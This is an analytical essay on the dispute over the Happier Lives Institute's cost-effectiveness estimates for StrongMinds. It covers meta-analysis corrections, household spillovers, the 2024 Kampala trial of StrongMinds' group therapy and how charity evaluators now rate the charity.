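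McGuire had already answered part of this in the comments on the Happier Lives Institute's *Evaluating StrongMinds*, which he posted in early 2023. He conceded that he should have published the plots, but he was reluctant to use a fixed-effect model because therapy programmes plainly differ and statisticians rarely think the model's assumption holds. Lewis agreed that random effects were a reasonable choice. He treated the gap between the two averages as a warning, as the Cochrane handbook, a standard guide to meta-analysis, recommends. The 0.18 is therefore not a better estimate of therapy's effect, and Lewis allowed that patients in the small studies might really have benefited more.

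McGuire also ran a range of statistical corrections and at first found that few of them much reduced therapy's advantage over cash. Lewis thought the plots made this impossible, so he checked the code and found an error that had set the standard error of many studies to exactly 1. He also found that HLI was measuring some corrections against estimates that already gave small studies less weight. After fixing the code error, McGuire got averages of 5.6 to 8 times cash, down from 9.4, depending on what he counted as a correction. These averages did not correct the spillover error that Snowden had found. Lewis put the figure at 5.3 once that was corrected too.

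McGuire had guessed that HLI would soften its recommendation if StrongMinds fell below 7 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and would drop it only if StrongMinds became less cost-effective than cash transfers. By that guess, HLI should probably have softened it before the July appeal. In July Plant said only that there are different ways to do a meta-analysis and that HLI would submit its new one for peer review. The Happier Lives Institute's *Talking through depression* (2023), published that November, has a section on correcting for publication bias.

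### A model that therapy could hardly lose

Lewis also fed different effect sizes into HLI's original model, which put StrongMinds at about 12 times cash.

| Effects in the meta-analysis | Effects in the five direct studies | Times cash |
|---|---|---|
| As HLI had them | As HLI had them | 12 |
| 0 | As HLI had them | 7 |
| As HLI had them | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3 |

Cash transfers matched StrongMinds only when Lewis set every effect to about 0.1. He concluded that HLI had not discovered that StrongMinds was excellent, because its model would have produced that result almost regardless of the data.

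Plant replied that he did not understand the complaint. Therapy costs about $150 per person and a cash transfer about $1,100, so therapy is more cost-effective unless it helps each person much less. He thought that if therapy's effect would have to be very small to reverse the result, we should be more confident in therapy.

HLI's 2021 figures partly support Plant. Cash produced 1.1 SD-years for $1,185. At $128 per patient, therapy needs to produce only 0.12 SD-years to be as cost-effective, about 7% of what HLI estimated. Therapy therefore still beats cash when its effects are halved, and this doesn't show that the model is faulty. With costs this far apart, there is no reason to expect cash to win unless therapy's effect is tiny, although Lewis thought that in a sound model cash should also win at some larger effect size.

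But a treatment that does nothing can't be cost-effective, however little it costs. With the meta-analysis set to zero, the remaining 7 came entirely from the five direct studies. If dozens of trials had found therapy useless, we would suspect that something was wrong with the five exceptions, but HLI's model could not discount them accordingly. McGuire had already conceded this. He wrote that if he thought therapy in general had an effect near zero, he would throw his analysis "in the bin", and he planned to link the two kinds of evidence so that lowering one would lower the other. He calculated that relying on the meta-analysis alone would lower the overall estimate by about 20%. Fixing the flaw would therefore change the result fairly little, provided the meta-analysis is itself sound.

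### The search for studies

A junior doctor training in psychiatry doubted that it was. She disclosed in her comment on the Happier Lives Institute appeal that she was Lewis's younger sister, and that he had donated to StrongMinds on her behalf as a Christmas present. She thought the arguments about statistics were somewhat beside the point because HLI had not chosen its studies properly.

HLI had limited its search to ten hours, had not clearly stated which studies would qualify, and had left no way for anyone to repeat the search. It rated programmes high, medium or low for "therapyness". One of the studies tested peer support to help women newly diagnosed with HIV take their medication, which she did not consider psychotherapy. In another, the control group's usual care included brief psychotherapy, while the treatment group got a mixture of other things. HLI also pooled scales for depression,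 anxiety and distress as if they measured the same thing.

Her account of the lopsided funnel plot differed from her brother's. She thought a hurried search would find the famous papers first, so the missing studies might be published and easy enough to find. That would make the problem easier to fix than publication bias, but it would give no more reason to trust the 2021 estimate. She advised HLI to withdraw its analysis, bring in specialists and have its plan reviewed before starting again, and she offered to help. When someone later asked whether HLI had been in touch, she said none of its current members had. HLI eventually carried out a systematic review, and The Unjournal, which arranges independent peer reviews, evaluated the November 2024 version.

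### Probation

Matt Lerner, research director of Founders Pledge, defended HLI even though he rated StrongMinds far lower than HLI did. Founders Pledge started from HLI's work and estimated StrongMinds at 5–6 times cash, then applied subjective discounts that brought this down to 1–2 times. Lerner agreed that HLI's enthusiasm for measuring wellbeing could lead it to make optimistic choices, but he didn't think HLI was corrupt. He said its mistakes were obvious because it was so open about its methods. Jason, a commenter who works in law, replied that most individual donors can't check the methods and rely on an evaluator to do it for them. He also pointed out that Giving What We Can still labelled StrongMinds "top-rated", although no evaluator it trusted now put the charity above 2.3 times cash.

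Jason suggested that many people had in effect put HLI on "epistemic probation", meaning that they scrutinised it more closely and gave it less benefit of the doubt, but that it could regain their trust. To do so, he thought, HLI would need to either withdraw its StrongMinds analysis or produce one that held up to outside scrutiny, set up checks against further errors, and go for a while without overstating its results. He didn't want donors to cut its funding in the meantime, since that would be like taking away a struggling student's tutor.

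Lewis also complained that HLI's advice page for donors still gave the uncorrected 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 four months after McGuire admitted the spillover error. Plant agreed that this was a reasonable objection and promised a fix within a week. He said HLI had been waiting to update the whole page at once and would have moved faster if the correction had changed its recommendation.

Plant called the idea of probation a "lightbulb moment", though he didn't think HLI deserved it. He listed four mistakes:

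- HLI had at first left the effects on households out of its comparison.
- Its 2022 recommendation was overconfident and clumsy.
- It had not made clear how little it relied on StrongMinds' own studies.
- It had made the errors in the spillover analysis that Snowden found.

Plant said HLI would consider publishing a page of its mistakes and would at least add a history of its estimates, but couldn't afford to pay people for finding errors. The list leaves out the missing funnel plots and the model's odd behaviour at zero, both of which McGuire had acknowledged months earlier.

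### Were the errors one-sided?

Lewis argued that HLI was biased because careless errors should fall on both sides, and HLI's kept favouring StrongMinds. HLI had won a prize from GiveWell for finding a flaw in its analysis of deworming, so it knew how to check this sort of work. It had also run the standard tests for publication bias on its cash studies, where they found no sign of it, but had left them out of its report on therapy. Lewis compared HLI to a football manager who sincerely believes that every decision should have gone his team's way, and did not accuse it of lying.

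Plant answered that researchers correct the errors they notice before they publish, so the ones that remain are those they missed. This explains why HLI could find other people's mistakes and not its own, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes tended in the same direction. The most likely reason is that people check a result more carefully when it disappoints them, so mistakes that produce welcome results survive more often. This is a common form of motivated reasoning and doesn't require bad faith.

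Plant was more convincing about why HLI's first pick had turned out to be its best. His thesis had given reasons to expect that people undervalue mental health, so HLI looked there first. He also thought that HLI had attracted more scrutiny than other evaluators because it published so much and challenged GiveWell, and that others might correct similar errors quietly. Nobody in the thread had tested this by examining another evaluator's work as closely.

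The errors were also less one-sided than Lewis claimed. HLI's outdated cost per patient, for instance, made StrongMinds look considerably worse. And critics who think an estimate is too high will mostly find errors that inflated it. But the missing plots are hard to explain by chance. McGuire admitted that the plots made therapy look bad and that his excuses for omitting them weren't very good.

### Strong evidence and the far future

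Another commenter, Jack, thought the evidence for StrongMinds was too weak for a top charity and suggested that donors fund a study of spillovers instead. Plant replied that requiring strong evidence may well rule out anything aimed at the long term, "whose effects we will never know", along with deworming, which depends largely on one long-term study. The comparison with longtermism is more interesting than the deworming example, which doesn't help Plant much because GiveWell had already dropped deworming from its top charities.

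Plant's argument works as a demand for consistency. Someone who funds work on extinction risk based on a guessed probability can't dismiss StrongMinds merely because its effects are uncertain. But lack of evidence was only part of the critics' complaint. There was substantial evidence about therapy, and the larger studies and the registered ones suggested smaller effects than HLI had used.

Longtermists also have more room for error, at least on the total view. In the example in Plant's thesis, with the arithmetic corrected, reducing extinction risk is 35 times as good as bednets. If the true effect is a fifth as large, reducing the risk is still 7 times as good, while the same cut takes StrongMinds from 7.5 times as good as cash to 1.5 times. But the figure of 35 depends on an assumption about how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred,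 a larger error than is likely in any trial of therapy.

Claims about therapy are also easier to test than claims about the far future. One commenter estimated that a solid trial of therapy would cost between the high six figures and the low seven, and a trial of StrongMinds was already under way, so a donor could wait for its results. Nobody can wait to see how the far future turns out. This difference is a good reason to ask for more evidence about therapy before giving, but it doesn't make claims about the far future any more credible.

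One of Plant's own objections to MacAskill's book is that longtermism lacks evidence. He can consistently object to that and still rely on weak evidence for StrongMinds if the difference is one of degree, since dozens of flawed trials are better than none. But then he has to say how much the flaws should lower the estimate for StrongMinds, which HLI had not yet done in July 2023.

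## The 2024 trial of StrongMinds and HLI's revised estimates

In November 2023, HLI lowered its estimate for StrongMinds from 62 WELLBYs per $1,000 to 30, or about 4 times the figure for cash transfers, with a 95% interval of 15 to 75. HLI had replaced its ten-hour search for studies with a systematic review, and had 74 studies left after removing outliers. It also corrected for publication bias, lowered its estimate of the benefit to other household members, and allowed for the possibility that StrongMinds does less good than the average therapy programme.

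The therapy's estimated benefit per patient fell much further than the estimate per $1,000, because StrongMinds' cost per patient had dropped from $170 to $63. At the new cost, 30 WELLBYs per $1,000 means about 1.9 WELLBYs per patient, down from 10.5. That was almost as low as GiveWell's estimate of 1.8, which HLI had disputed eight months earlier.

Lewis still objected that correcting for missing studies does not correct for badly run ones. He also pointed out that every published trial of StrongMinds' therapy was unregistered, and that the registered trial, by independent researchers, was not yet published. HLI knew that this trial had found a small effect but did not have permission to use the figures. As a placeholder, HLI took the effect from the 2003 Ugandan trial on which StrongMinds had modelled its programme and divided it by 20, giving about 0.17 WELLBYs per patient.

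### The trial in Kampala

The results came out in July 2024. Baird, Ozler and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, worked with StrongMinds and BRAC, a charity that runs clubs for teenage girls. They screened girls aged 13 to 19 who lived near 106 clubs in and around Kampala, and enrolled 1,919 whose answers suggested moderate or severe depression. Then they assigned the clubs at random to three groups:

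- 36 clubs carried on as usual.
- 35 clubs offered 14 weekly sessions of group therapy in late 2019.
- 35 clubs offered the same therapy, followed by $69 in cash.

The clubs' own mentors led the sessions after six days of training from StrongMinds. The main outcome was the share of girls with minimal depression, meaning a score of 4 or less on a 24-point questionnaire.

| | Control group | Effect of therapy | Effect of adding cash to therapy |
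|---|---|---|---|
| Just after therapy | 25.6% | +3.1 percentage points (not statistically significant) | Cash not yet paid |
| 12 months | 18.4% | +5.4 percentage points | About −10 percentage points |
| 24 months | About 25% | +0.4 percentage points (not statistically significant) | About −7 percentage points |

A second questionnaire, on general distress, showed a clearer gain of 6.1 percentage points just after therapy, but that gain had also disappeared by 24 months. Even at 12 months, average scores on both questionnaires had improved by less than 0.1 SDs, and therapy had not reduced moderate or severe depression. Most of the improvement came from girls whose scores were already close to the cut-off. Girls offered therapy were also somewhat more likely to be in school at 12 months and less likely to have married, but most of these effects were not statistically significant after correcting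 for the number of outcomes tested.

The harm from cash surprised the researchers. Girls who got both therapy and cash did no better than the control group. The money arrived in March 2020, just before Uganda's lockdown, and 81% of the girls felt they had to give some of it to family or friends. One had wanted to start selling fruit but spent the money on food for her guardians, who had lost their work. Baird and colleagues suggest that such frustration explains the result, though they call their evidence exploratory. No club offered cash alone, so the trial didn't test whether therapy beats cash, or whether cash would have done harm by itself.

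Therapy cost $48 for each girl offered it. Baird and colleagues calculated that preventing one case of depression for a year cost $916, or about $18,400 per disability-adjusted life-year after adjusting for local prices. By a common rule of thumb, a treatment is cost-effective if its cost per disability-adjusted life-year is no more than one to three times a country's GDP per person. Uganda's GDP per person was $2,345 in the same units, so the programme's cost was 2.6 times the rule's upper limit.

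Lewis converted the trial's results into effect sizes himself in the comments on the Happier Lives Institute appeal. He got effects of roughly d = 0.1 and a total benefit of 0.1–0.25 SD-years per girl, depending on which outcome he used and how long he assumed the benefit lasted. HLI's 2023 analysis had predicted an initial effect of 0.39 from the wider research. Lewis owed nothing on his $5,000 pledge, and his forecast that StrongMinds would be at most twice as cost-effective as cash held up, at least judging by this trial alone. HLI later calculated that, based only on the trial, StrongMinds would be 0.9 times as cost-effective as cash.

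### A pilot with teenagers

HLI's main reply is that the trial tested a programme StrongMinds had never run before and no longer runs in the same way. StrongMinds had not previously treated girls who were out of school, used youth mentors or worked through a partner organisation, as Baird and colleagues also noted. It has since stopped using young people from the community to lead adolescent groups and relies more on teachers and health workers. Adults now make up 82% of its clients. In the trial, 44% of the girls offered therapy never came to a session, compared with 4% of StrongMinds' own clients after referral.

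This is a good reason not to read the result as an estimate for adult women. But some of the differences explain less than they seem to. When HLI looked only at girls who attended at least once, the benefit rose from 0.15 to just 0.21 WELLBYs. The pandemic may have shortened the effect, but it can't explain why the effect was already small when researchers surveyed the girls between November 2019 and February 2020. And StrongMinds now delivers 78% of its therapy through partners, although most of these are government health workers and teachers.

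HLI adjusted the trial's result for attendance, course length, the girls' age and the use of a partner. After a further correction for how trials select depressed people, the benefit was 0.19 WELLBYs per patient, while HLI's analysis of the wider research implies about 1.4. If the trial is unrepresentative, most of the gap must come from things HLI couldn't measure, such as the mentors' inexperience. StrongMinds told HLI that weekend sessions had made supervision hard for its staff, but Baird and colleagues describe supervision through scheduled and surprise visits, immediate feedback and weekly meetings.

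The best direct evidence on adults is a study of 371 women in Uganda, which Peterson and colleagues completed in 2024. Six months on, the women who had received StrongMinds' therapy scored 6.2 points better on a 27-point depression scale than the control group. In the Kampala trial, the difference just after therapy was 0.3 points on a 24-point scale. But where the women in the 2024 study lived determined who got therapy, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and HLI left the study out of its calculation.

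StrongMinds has also run a randomised comparison of six therapy sessions with eight, which can't show whether either is better than no therapy. In July 2025 it was still trying to raise $1 million for an upcoming randomised trial.

### Why the estimate went up

Four months after the trial came out, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) raised HLI's estimate for StrongMinds from 30 to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. The whole increase came from a lower cost per patient.

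| | HLI, early 2023 | GiveWell, 2023 | HLI, November 2023 | HLI, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs per patient, including household | 10.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Cost per patient | $170 | $105 | $63 | $45 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 62 | 17 | 30 | 40 |
| Times cash | 7.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

HLI's estimate of the benefit per patient now matched GiveWell's, though HLI used a different method and StrongMinds had since shortened its programme. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate is now lower than HLI's almost entirely because GiveWell used a higher cost. StrongMinds looks good today mainly because it has become so cheap. At the old cost of $170, HLI's new estimate would be under 11 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 1.4 times cash.

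Several of HLI's changes respond directly to its 2023 critics. HLI extracted results for 127 therapy programmes and had reviewers rate each study's risk of bias twice. It dropped 34 programmes with a high risk, along with every effect larger than 2 SDs, which left 84 trials with 25,363 participants. Effects in the Iranian trials, almost a quarter of the total, were about 0.27 SDs larger than in the others. HLI could not identify a reason, so it used the lower figure. These changes largely address the complaints about the hurried search and the quality of the studies. They address Lewis's point about registration only indirectly, since HLI's main model adjusts for the time since treatment and for Iranian studies but not for registration.

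HLI tried several corrections for publication bias, which ranged from cutting the estimated effect by 62% to increasing it by 10%. It used the average, a 31% cut, which is about double GiveWell's 15% and more than McGuire had been willing to accept in 2023. With the largest cut, StrongMinds would produce about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 3.4 times as many as cash transfers.

HLI now largely agrees with Snowden about spillovers. It no longer relies on the three studies he criticised. The two best studies it could find, one of them a large trial that measured effects between spouses, suggest a spillover of 12%. Calculating the spillover separately for each kind of family relationship gives 21%. HLI's researchers gave the two figures equal weight and settled on 16%, which is close to GiveWell's 15% and near the middle of Snowden's guess of 5–25%.

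HLI still does not lower its estimates to account for therapy working less well at scale, although McGuire once said he would accept a reduction of up to 20%. It also does not adjust for patients in trials telling researchers what they want to hear, because it expects this to affect studies of cash transfers to a similar degree.

How long the benefit lasts also remains uncertain. Four results from very long follow-ups would double the total effect if taken at face value, so HLI chose an estimate halfway between doing that and excluding them. Without them, the estimate would be about 29 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 3.8 times as many as cash transfers. Baird and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how long benefits last. Therapy with home visits still helped mothers in Pakistan after seven years, and a programme in Goa still had effects after five, but peer-led programmes for mothers in South Asia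 had none after three or four.

Lewis kept pressing his criticisms. The Happier Lives Institute replied that it had discussed his earlier comments and largely decided against revisions. It said it had already considered some of the comments, would return to others but didn't expect them to matter much, and disagreed with the rest.

### How much should one trial count?

HLI combined three kinds of evidence. The figures below include the benefit to the patient's household.

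| Evidence | Weight | WELLBYs per patient | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 trials of therapy in poorer countries | 64% | 2.28 | 51 |
| StrongMinds' own before-and-after scores | 16% | 1.68 | 38 |
| The Kampala trial | 20% | 0.31 | 7 |
| Combined | 100% | 1.80 | 40 |

HLI also included the before-and-after scores, which is strange because they show the same 13-point average fall in depression that McGuire had conceded was implausible. HLI compared them with control groups from other trials, then roughly halved the result because many effects in psychology turn out smaller when other researchers repeat the study. Leaving these scores out would barely change the total.

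StrongMinds would keep its recommendation even if the Kampala trial had found no effect. With a weight of 20%, a result of zero would lower the estimate only from 40 to about 39 WELLBYs per $1,000. The trial would need more than 70% of the weight to bring the estimate below 20, and more than 95% to bring it down to the level of cash, which produces 7.55. Therapy is now so cheap that even the tiny benefit in the trial nearly matches cash per dollar spent.

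This recalls Lewis's complaint about a model in which therapy would almost always come out ahead, but the new model favours therapy less strongly than the old one. In the 2021 model, StrongMinds was still 7 times as cost-effective as cash transfers when the meta-analysis's effect was set to zero. In the new model, the same change leaves StrongMinds about as cost-effective as cash, based on the other two sources.

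The trial's 20% weight matters a great deal and is partly a judgement. HLI began with a Bayesian calculation, which gives more weight to more precise evidence. Its result for the trial was 17.5%. Four researchers then adjusted the weights for quality and relevance, and HLI averaged their answers. The trial would have had a weight of 3% if HLI had included it in the meta-analysis like any other study.

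Some critics think the calculation wrongly uses the precision of therapy's average effect to judge a single programme. Many trials together can estimate the average very precisely, but any one programme may be far from it. In the simplest Bayesian model, the weight on a new trial is P/(P + v), where P is the variance of our estimate before the trial and v is the variance of the trial's own estimate. If we know the average effect with a standard error of 0.05, and the new trial has a standard error of 0.1, the trial gets a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01), or 20%. But HLI found that true effects vary between programmes with a variance of about 0.15. Adding this to P to account for the differences between programmes raises the trial's weight to 94%.

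McGuire and colleagues consider this approach inappropriate and say it wouldn't change the results much. A weight of 94% would be right only for a trial of the programme that donors are funding. If the pilot has no more in common with StrongMinds' current work than any other therapy programme does, it should get little more than its 3%. I would give it much more than that, since StrongMinds designed the therapy and trained the mentors, but it is hard to say how much more. At 50%, with the rest of the weight shared out as before, StrongMinds would produce about 28 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 3.7 times as many as cash transfers.

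HLI has said it would lower its assessment of StrongMinds if a trial of similar size, testing a programme closer to the current one, found equally small effects.

### How the evaluators rate StrongMinds

StrongMinds no longer has HLI's highest estimate among therapy charities. HLI estimates that Friendship Bench, which offers one-to-one problem-solving therapy in Zimbabwe, produces 49 WELLBYs per $1,000, down from 58 in 2023 but still 6.4 times as many as cash transfers. It produces less benefit per client than StrongMinds, at 0.80 WELLBYs, but costs only $16.50 per client. Its evidence also looks stronger, because four randomised trials have tested its therapy. However, the average client attends only 1.12 of six possible sessions, while people in the trials attended closer to five. HLI assumes that the first session provides a large share of the benefit. If the benefit were proportional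 to the number of sessions attended, Friendship Bench would produce 23 WELLBYs per $1,000, about 3 times as many as cash transfers.

HLI rates the evidence for both charities as "low to moderate", which is more cautious than its "confident" recommendation of 2022. In July 2025, it still described StrongMinds as among the most cost-effective and well-evidenced life-improving charities it had studied in depth (Happier Lives Institute, 2025). Its page for donors now describes the Kampala trial and explains why HLI gives it limited weight.

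The Unjournal published an outside evaluation of HLI's work in June 2025, and McGuire and colleagues call it "very positive". HLI had not yet submitted the meta-analysis to an academic journal when it released the 2024 report. Baird and colleagues published the final version of their paper on the trial, *Therapy, mental health, and human capital accumulation among adolescent girls in Uganda* (2025), in the Journal of Development Economics.

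By the summer of 2024, Giving What We Can no longer recommended StrongMinds, though donors could still give to it through its website. At that point, Giving What We Can had not checked the quality of HLI's research or reached a conclusion about it. HLI's response to Giving What We Can's evaluation agreed with many of the points, disputed others and called the evaluation "an important milestone in our growth".

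Founders Pledge still listed StrongMinds as an active recommendation that summer, on the grounds that group therapy can "durably reduce depression symptoms". The trial had come out only about two weeks earlier, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the benefits last, at least for teenagers.

GiveWell estimated in 2023, before the trial and before StrongMinds' costs fell, that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants. At the new cost of $45 per patient, GiveWell's figure of 1.8 WELLBYs per patient implies 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with the 70 that its model gave for bednets. The trial is a reason to lower the 1.8, so bednets would probably stay ahead on GiveWell's assumptions about the value of saving a life.
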